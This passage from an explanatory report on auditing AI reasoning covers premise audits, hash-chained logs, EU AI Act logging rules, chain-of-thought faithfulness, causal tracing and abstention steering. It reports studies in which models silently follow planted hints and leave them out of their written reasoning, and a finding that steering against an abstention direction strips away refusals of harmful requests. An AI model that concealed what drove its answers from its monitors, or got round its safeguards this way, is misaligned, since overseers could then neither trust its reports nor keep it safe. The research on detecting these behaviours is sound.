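The program always applies the first check, but that check tests only whether a link exists. The claim that 100 mg is right for the child would pass if it were linked to the adult handbook. The third check would stop it if somebody had made "the source covers patients of this age" a required sub-claim. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking claims to evidence doesn't guarantee that the claims are correct, and offers worked examples rather than a performance test.

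### Sorting the premises before reasoning starts

TRACE and argument graphs check an argument after a model has drafted it, whereas *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) has the model examine its premises first. The model begins by listing the premises needed to answer a question, without answering it, each labelled as given, inferred or missing. An auditing prompt then labels each premise as supported or missing, using only the question and what clearly follows from it, and these labels override the earlier ones. Finally, the model answers from the supported premises alone. If an essential premise is missing, it must give a conditional answer or explain why it can't give an exact one.

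Suppose a train covers 120 miles in three hours, and the question is how long the next 180 miles will take. The distance and time are given, and the average speed of 40 miles per hour is inferred from them. If the premise that the train keeps that speed is missing from the question, the answer should be "4.5 hours if the speed stays the same".

Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that if the audit makes no mistakes, the answer depends on no unsupported premise. The proof is short because they define the method as one whose answers depend only on the question and the supported premises. A real language model is only told to ignore unsupported premises, which still appear in the third prompt, and the same model does the auditing.

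For an audit that makes mistakes, they bound the increase in risk:

added risk ≤ Σᵢ βᵢqᵢuᵢ + Σᵢ αᵢpᵢΔᵢ

In the first sum, qᵢ is the chance that premise i is unsupported, βᵢ the chance that the audit then accepts it, and uᵢ the chance that the answer then uses it. In the second, αᵢ is the chance that the audit rejects the premise when it is supported, pᵢ is how often the ideal answer needs it, and Δᵢ is the most that losing it can add to the error rate. For ten premises with q = 0.2, β = 0.1, u = 1, α = 0.05, p = 0.8 and Δ = 0.5, each sum comes to 0.2, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by up to 40 percentage points. The bound is deliberately cautious, but it shows how small auditing errors can add up over a long argument.

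The experiments used three small models, all from 2024 or earlier, on three sets of school mathematics problems. With the method, Mistral-7B solved 48% of the problems in GSM8K, 64% in MultiArith and 74% in SVAMP, which was 4 to 8 points better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The headline gain of 45 points on MultiArith is measured against a different baseline, which takes the most common of 20 answers and often did worse in these experiments than a single attempt. The strongest model, Phi-3.5, improved only marginally. DeepSeek-7B scored 90% on GSM8K but only 52% on MultiArith, whose problems are generally easier, and the paper doesn't explain why.

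These tests measure accuracy, not how often an unsupported premise affected an answer. Their problems are also meant to be solvable from the text, so they are a poor test of whether a model notices missing information.

### What a tamper-evident log adds

Someone with a motive can alter a record after a bad outcome. To expose this, engineers use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change at all. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a small software library that chains log entries together:

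hᵢ = SHA-256(contentᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and hᵢ is the fingerprint of entry i. Because each fingerprint depends on the previous one, changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Entries can be sources, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions or human sign-offs. Each links to the earlier entries it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a decision back to the documents behind it.

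Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change, as expected from the mathematics. Recording took about 22 microseconds per entry, up from 0.24 without the chain, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. This is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to write an answer.

The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. Someone who controls the storage could also alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes. The remedy is to regularly publish the latest hash somewhere the log's owner cannot change it, which Nakrani leaves to future work. Wang and colleagues found that the agent-tracing systems they reviewed do not report even this basic protection.

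### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help public authorities decide who gets benefits, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 gives organisations that use the systems a similar duty.

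Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets loose requirements for what a log contains. It lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Those entries are the times of use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention assumptions, links from conclusions to evidence, or protection against tampering.

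None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service regularly updates. The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit some duties, including logging, for regulated products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. If the dose assistant counts as a medical device, its final logging duties may therefore depend on a decision the Commission must make by August 2027.

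### What a complete record can miss

Nobody can withdraw or audit an assumption that isn't listed. If the dose assistant doesn't record its assumption that children need the same amount per kilogram as adults, a TMS can't withdraw it, the auditing prompt can't mark it, and the hash chain protects an incomplete record. An empty assumptions field may mean that the answer needed no assumptions or that the model failed to identify them. Required fields help only with assumptions that a designer anticipated.

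Hashing takes little computation, but the rest of the record may take much more. Writing and auditing premises requires extra calls to a model, and in the worst case an exact calculation over k missing yes-or-no premises must consider 2ᵏ combinations, the same growth that affects labels. Nakrani's software can store a document's hash instead of the document, which saves space and protects confidential data. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a file is the one the system used, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so the hospital still has to keep its old handbooks.

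A complete record can still describe bad reasoning, as with the child's dose, and it helps only if somebody spots the mistake in time. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the accuracy of answers, and Nakrani tested the speed and integrity of a log, but neither measured whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they have better records.

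## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it isn't necessarily a record of how the model reached it. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm might write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. The "13" is already part of the input when the network computes the "30", so the network can use it. But it doesn't have to, and the answer may come from elsewhere in the prompt or from a similar problem in the training text.

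Many researchers rely on the written reasoning anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers make central claims that depend on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35.

### Valid, supported and faithful

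An auditor has to check separately whether the written reasoning is valid, supported and faithful. It is valid if each step follows from the ones before, and supported if the cited evidence backs up the steps. Even valid, well-supported reasoning is unfaithful if something else caused the answer.

Suppose the dose assistant writes: "The handbook gives 5 mg per kilogram. The patient weighs 70 kg. The dose is 350 mg." The arithmetic is valid and the handbook supports the premise. But if the prompt also contained the previous patient's chart, with a dose of 350 mg, the model may have copied the number from there. A pharmacist would find nothing wrong with the text, and the model might also recommend 350 mg for the next patient, who weighs 50 kg.

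Text can also be faithful but invalid, if the model reasoned badly and wrote down how. Barez and colleagues count validity among their conditions for faithfulness, though they concede that a model's own reasoning can be wrong. Keeping the two separate is more useful, because an auditor wants to see bad reasoning where it occurs. They also describe text that is neither faithful nor valid. In their example, a model writes that a triangle's third side is 16 cm, then uses 13 cm when adding up the sides a few lines later and gets the perimeter right, without mentioning the correction.

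### Planting a hint

Researchers can't simply read off the cause of an answer, so they plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and keep only the cases where the answer changes to B. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

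disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and according to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

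Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, disclose such influences more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. The rate fell to 25% when the hint was a black square next to an option, and to nearly zero when the user objected and asked "Are you sure?" Chua and Evans suspect that older training methods, which scored the whole response, rewarded tidy explanations. When they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to the ones that left out the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

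Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated that design on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers. Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

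| What the hint said | Answers changed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. On the same cases, a combination of keyword rules and three other judges gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints. Some silent changes may also be due to chance, since Chua and Evans found that models switch 1–5% of their answers for unrelated reasons. A disclosure rate is therefore better for comparing models or hints within one study than for measuring how honest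 a model is.

Whether an auditor finds a disclosure also depends on which text they read. In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A hospital that stored only the final answers would lose most of the disclosures.

The dose assistant would get much of its information from searches and patient files rather than from the nurse's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models…*, tested the effect of this difference on 15 open-weight models with 5,100 prompts. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and either the user's message or emails returned by a tool reveal the user's politics. Among answers that followed the user's preference, the written reasoning included the decision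 to do so less often when the information came through the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the 15 models. Disclosure was also less frequent when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails than when it read a summary.

Telling the models to say how each source shaped the answer narrowed the gap in silent following for seven of them but widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed because silent following of the user's message rose. The questions were about opinions, so the numbers may not carry over to drug doses, but the result is a reason not to test a system only with hints typed into the chat.

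*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that any short explanation of a huge parallel computation has to leave things out, so text that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. This objection is fair for minor influences but less convincing when the hint changed the answer, because the text then omits the fact the auditor most needs. Some text is also false. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model made up arithmetic that arrived at 4, and researchers who traced its activations found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

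### Hiding the evidence behind a step

A related test removes something from the prompt instead of adding it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its reasoning as a list of claims, each with the passages it cites and a stated confidence c. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the context supports the claim. It does this once with the full context (p₁) and once with the cited passages blanked out (p₀). The test then measures the distance between two probabilities a and b in bits, a unit of information:

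D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The software flags a step if its evidence supplies fewer bits, D(p₁, p₀), than are needed to justify its confidence, D(c, p₀).

Suppose the dose assistant outputs, with 90% confidence, the claim that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram and cites a handbook passage. The verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.05 without the passage and 0.70 with it, perhaps because the passage describes a slightly different form of the drug.

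- Needed: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.95) = 3.43 bits
- Supplied: 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.95) = 2.17 bits

The software flags the step. If the passage had raised the probability to 0.95, it would have supplied 3.82 bits and the step would have passed.

The test is less demanding than its formula suggests. When c and p₁ are both above p₀, as here, a claim passes exactly when p₁ is at least c. The verdict therefore depends only on whether 0.70 reaches 0.90, and the result of blanking out the passage doesn't affect it. A claim with p₀ = 0.89, p₁ = 0.91 and c = 0.90 would pass, although its passage supplied only 0.003 bits. An auditor who wants to know whether a passage mattered should check the bits supplied as well as the verdict.

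Karim and colleagues replaced the stated confidence with a fixed target of 0.75. On a synthetic task, Mistral-7B had to recall a value that appeared before 2,048 tokens of filler. Answers whose reasoning passed the test were right 99.5% of the time, and flagged answers were right 63.7% of the time. On 369 reading-comprehension questions, the figures for a Llama model were 83.3% and 61.5%. Only 21.1% of the Llama model's answers passed, and most of the flagged ones were right, so the test is useful for deciding which answers to check first but too strict for deciding which to reject.

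The test measures whether the written reasoning is well supported, not whether it shows how the model reached its answer. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could choose an answer first and then write a well-supported argument for it.

### Documents that are cited and documents that matter

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, test which sources influenced an answer in systems that retrieve documents first. They remove one document at a time, have the model answer again and score the difference:

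influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the documents cited)

In their worked example, a small Qwen model received ten documents and the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered yes and cited the two right documents, so an ordinary citation check would have given it full marks. The removal test sorted the ten documents like this:

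| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch the citation-influence gap. The example is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The threshold is normally the median score of the ten documents, so at least half of them count as influential almost by definition. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the "weak" cited document must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed nearly everything the score measures, and the score counts rewording as well as changes of substance. The method can also miss real influence. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model relied on that fact.

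Faizan and Alharthi also don't know how common the gap is. They ran the system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test because it needs about 11 runs per question. The system scored 53.53% for accuracy and 71.55% for citing the right documents. A hospital might accept that many runs for a few disputed answers, but not for every answer.

### Changing the reasoning itself

Tests that add hints or remove documents show whether the written reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer. To find out whether the reasoning is itself a cause, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. They also inserted mistakes to see whether the answer would follow them. For example, if the altered reasoning gave 5! as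 100 instead of 120, they would check whether the model answered 100.

How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied greatly by task. Cutting the reasoning short changed fewer than 10% of answers on three sets of mostly school-level science questions, but more than 60% on algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from extra computing time alone. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the phrasing did not carry hidden information. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 175 billion parameters depended less on its written reasoning than one with 13 billion.

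Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, from 21,238 continuations:

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
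| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In 94.5% of the school mathematics cases, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the altered step. Steps in the mathematics set were altered differently from those in the others, but even when Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error rate was 16 times as high on the hardest arithmetic (64.5%) as on school mathematics. The pattern was weaker in a small model trained for reasoning, which followed altered steps less often.

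So the text influences the answer more on harder tasks. This doesn't prove that the text contains everything that matters, and a model may simply be easier to mislead on hard tasks. Jia and Mu also point out that monitoring the text is difficult because it carries little information about the answer on easy tasks, while on hard tasks a wrong step can spoil the answer before a monitor intervenes.

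### Tasks too hard to do without writing

In theory, hard tasks should force a model to put its reasoning into the text. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of consecutive operations per token. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, explains that such a network can't solve problems that need more and more consecutive steps as the input grows, unless it writes down intermediate results. Each written result goes back through the layers as input, so the model can do longer calculations by writing more text.

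One puzzle in a 2026 study by Dhoot starts with x = 3 and replaces x three times with the remainder of 83x + 15 after division by 97. The values are 70, 5 and 42, and a solver has to find 5 before it can find 42. With enough repetitions, the puzzle needs more sequential steps than a model with a fixed number of layers can carry out in one pass.

Dhoot tested whether models find it harder to use a hint silently when they have to calculate which option it means. The experiment repeated one that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models, this time with 11 models and 60 questions. When the hint stated a wrong answer outright, every model silently followed it more often than it chose that option without a hint, by between 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B) and 38 (GPT-5.5). When the model had to calculate which option the hint meant, the increase was at most 5 points, and models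 that used the hint worked it out openly. But the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to, so the experiment doesn't show that they were unable to hide their reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that models use for difficult work rather than a narrative of every step. It also suggests asking whether the chain of thought contains enough for developers to monitor a model. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that even if a model needs its written reasoning to get the right answer, some of the relevant computation may never appear there.

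The evidence supports both readings, but for different tasks. The hint experiments show that the text can mislead an auditor when a model could have answered without writing it. A model could multiply 5 mg by 20 kg that way, so the assistant's neat working for the six-year-old's dose is weak evidence of how it reached 100 mg. The altered-step experiments and the theory give more reason to trust the text as a record of a long calculation, such as a week's schedule for a dozen interacting drugs.

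As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Most of the models in Dhoot's study needed to write out their working to multiply numbers of three or more digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models usually showed their work even on puzzles they could solve without it, but Dhoot warns that they might stop if developers trained them against a monitor that reads their reasoning. A hospital that had tested its assistant's written reasoning would therefore need to repeat the tests with every new model.

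## What can causal tracing inside a model establish?

A pharmacist can't tell from the dose assistant's written reasoning whether the model calculated 350 mg or copied it from the previous patient's chart. Causal tracing, which many researchers call activation patching, offers a way to test this inside the network. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the technique in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find out where a model recalls facts.

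### Running the same prompt three times

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing compares three runs:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the software stores every activation.
- In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
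- In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run and lets the later layers continue from there.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the restored run. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the result as the share of the lost probability that returns:

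(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

Restoring that one activation recovers 75% of the drop. Repeating the third run for every layer and token produces a map of where restoration recovers the most.

Meng and colleagues drew such maps for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes information at one position. Restoring the output of one MLP did almost nothing, so the team restored the outputs from ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the end of the subject's name, this recovered up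 to 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

These are averages, but an auditor usually wants to explain one answer. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive activations were at the first word of the name rather than the last.

### What a recovery of 75% means

Information passes from layer to layer, so several activations along the same route may each recover 75%. The 75% therefore doesn't make any one activation three-quarters of the cause. Restoring the final activation at the last position always recovers 100%, because the model computes its answer from that vector, but this doesn't show where the fact came from.

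*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring clean activations in a corrupted run shows whether they are sufficient for the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run shows whether they are necessary. If two components of the dose assistant each carry the patient's weight, restoring either one brings back the answer, so both look important. But neither looks important when only one is corrupted, because the other still carries the weight and the answer doesn't change.

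The result also depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the random noise with a swap, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL's MLPs showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out with swaps. Across their settings, the noise peaks were two to five times as high. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise feeds the network inputs unlike any it normally receives and so disrupts how it works. They recommend swaps but don't dismiss the results from noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak.

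In the pharmacist's case, what the auditor corrupts determines what the test can detect. If the model had copied 350 from the old chart and the auditor changed the patient's weight from 70 kg to 50 kg, the clean and corrupted runs would both give 350. There would be no drop to recover, and the formula would divide by zero. To test for copying, the auditor has to corrupt the chart.

### Components that hide each other's importance

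A component can matter a lot and still seem unimportant when researchers remove it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect and partly compensate. This makes it unclear whether the layer that normally produces the answer or the one that takes over is responsible for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in the later layers of several models, though it was incomplete and noisy.

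Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is nothing of the kind. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they turned it down in steps. A setting of λ = 1 left it as normal, 0 removed it and −1 reversed it. The contribution of many later components then followed a straight line:

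contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the main signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes against the verdict whenever the main neurons push for it. Suppose a main neuron raises the score for "true" by 10 and a counterweight responds by lowering it by 4. Removing the neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by only 6. The test therefore understates the neuron's direct effect, even though no other component has switched on to compensate for the loss.

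Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ in the rest of the network. The straight line also holds only between λ = −1 and λ = 1.

### Where a fact shows up and where to change it

Meng and colleagues used their maps to decide where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, changes a stored fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers with the strongest traces.

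Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing results with editing success for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and found no useful connection. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

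One reason to treat these figures with caution is that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, layer choice explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. In their view, tracing shows where information is present while the model runs, which is a different question from where to intervene.

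Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location in a model, and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the model stores the information at that location. If a vendor says it has found and corrected the place where the dose assistant stores its age limit, a test may confirm that the limit is now correct, but not that it is stored in that place.

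### Following a pathway from a name to an answer

Causal tracing shows that an activation affects a model's output but not what the activation represents, and a single neuron often has several unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through a second network that is easier to interpret. They trained this network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, units that are usually inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

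For each prompt, software then draws an attribution graph, with features as points and their influence on one another as links. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates the strength of a link by multiplying the source feature's activation by the weight of the connection. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature. The software removes weak links, and researchers group related features by hand. Extra points called error nodes account for the difference between the imitation and the original model, and nobody can interpret these nodes.

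For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. A graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

They used the same method to study how Claude declines to answer questions about people it doesn't know. A "can't answer" pathway is on by default. Features that respond to known names, such as Michael Jordan, switch it off, and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, the pathway stays on and the model declines to answer.

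The pathway can misfire when a name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, can be enough to switch off "can't answer" and lead the model to make up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues supported this account by intervening on the features, which could make the model decline or fabricate an answer. A similar pathway in the dose assistant would not reliably keep it within its validated domain. The name of a common drug might switch off "can't answer" when the nurse asks about the six-year-old, even though the model has learned only the adult dose.

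Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call them a biased sample. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of their checks are weaker than they look, because the experimental set-up guarantees that certain effects will match the graph. They regard changes in the model's output as the best test.

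The first graphs did not explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations for this. A newer method, ACC++, extracts the relevant components from a single run without a substitute network or patching. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applied it to sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". In three models, the set of components that produced the answer changed with the structure of the sentence, although the sets fell into a few groups. An explanation of one prompt may therefore not hold when the prompt is reworded.

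### Directions that make a model abstain

Two studies from November 2026 looked for abstention in the activations as a whole rather than in separate features. Both compared the average activation for questions a model should decline with the average for questions it can answer. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 5) for unanswerable questions and (2, 1) for answerable ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction from "answer" to "abstain", (0.6, 0.8). Researchers can then add or subtract a multiple of this direction while the model writes, which they call steering, and see whether the model abstains more or less.

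Lim and colleagues computed separate directions for questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. They then extracted the direction that the three had most in common. To test it, they took answerable questions that the models had been willing to answer and added the shared direction. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and in a sample of 200 it agreed with people 89% of the time. The ranges below are for the three main models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

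| Prompts | Abstained normally | Shared direction added | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions of the three original kinds | 0% | 78–100% | 1–12% |
| General-knowledge questions, not used to find the direction | 0% | 88–93% | 1–13% |
| Small talk | 8–14% | 64–90% | 4–10% |

Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. On unanswerable questions where the five models had always abstained, their abstention rates fell to between 1% and 41%. A random direction of the same size also lowered the rates, to 56–95%, so some of the drop comes from disturbing the network in any direction.

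Steering did not make the models better at recognising what they didn't know. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person, though the correct answer is Cleopatra. Llama normally gave a friendly reply to "Hey man, what's up?", but with the direction added it objected that there was no earlier conversation or context. Lim and colleagues therefore leave open whether the direction represents abstention in particular or a general tendency to withhold a response.

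Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled more tightly for other differences between the questions. They wrote matched pairs that share a template and differ only in whether there is a reason to abstain. For example, they paired "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with the same question about an invented novel. They used 64 pairs to compute each of three directions, for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Adding the matching direction increased abstention on ambiguous questions and questions about invented things, and subtracting it reduced abstention for all three reasons. Steering worked best in the middle layers. Directions from matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated sets of questions.

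Different reasons for abstaining seem to share some structure, but not much. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for perpendicular ones. Lim and colleagues' three directions had similarities of 0.24 to 0.57. Itai and colleagues' directions had similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19 at the layers where steering worked best, perhaps because the matched pairs removed incidental similarities. Even these low values exceed chance, since a random direction in the same model typically scores within about 0.02 of zero.

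Because of this overlap, subtracting the direction for one kind of refusal can also weaken another. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, a model that had correctly said it could not recall an invented film character instead named a made-up actress who played her. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less when it lacked knowledge but barely affected its safety refusals. Lim and colleagues found a more dangerous effect when they subtracted a shared direction computed only from harmless questions. Their three main models then responded to 72–100% of harmful requests, up from 5% or less. A hospital that used this method to make its assistant less hesitant could weaken its safety refusals without noticing.

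Both teams worked with small models. Itai and colleagues tested two, with three and four billion parameters. They built their test questions the same way as the questions used to find the directions, so nobody knows how well the directions work out of distribution.

### Whether an auditor could use such traces today

An auditor needs access to the model's activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it possible to draw attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training the substitute networks. A hospital that rents a closed model over the internet can use neither tool on it and has to rely on the vendor.

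The work is also slow and needs experts. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, people still had to derive the final pathway from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, reports average times of 23 and 46 minutes per graph for two models on one high-end graphics processor. In a language model, each graph explains the choice of a single token, so a long answer may need many graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* is one attempt to automate the reading of graphs, but its evidence comes only from short factual prompts and a model with two billion parameters.

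The finished graphs are a rough guide to how much each feature matters. *DifFRACT* compared each feature's influence in its graphs with the effect of removing that feature. The median rank correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

Replication has progressed further for the method than for particular findings. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. But the evidence for the known-name pathway comes from a study of one Claude model released in 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues can't guarantee that the mechanisms they found operate beyond the examples they studied. The evidence for abstention directions is broader. Two teams independently found them in Llama and Qwen models, and one team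 also found them in Gemma.

Causal traces can't yet certify why a system gave a particular answer. They could support a narrow claim if the auditor chooses the corruption, the measure and the threshold before seeing any results, because each choice can change the outcome. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses tracing more narrowly, only on selected tokens in a model's written reasoning, to detect text that doesn't match the computation.

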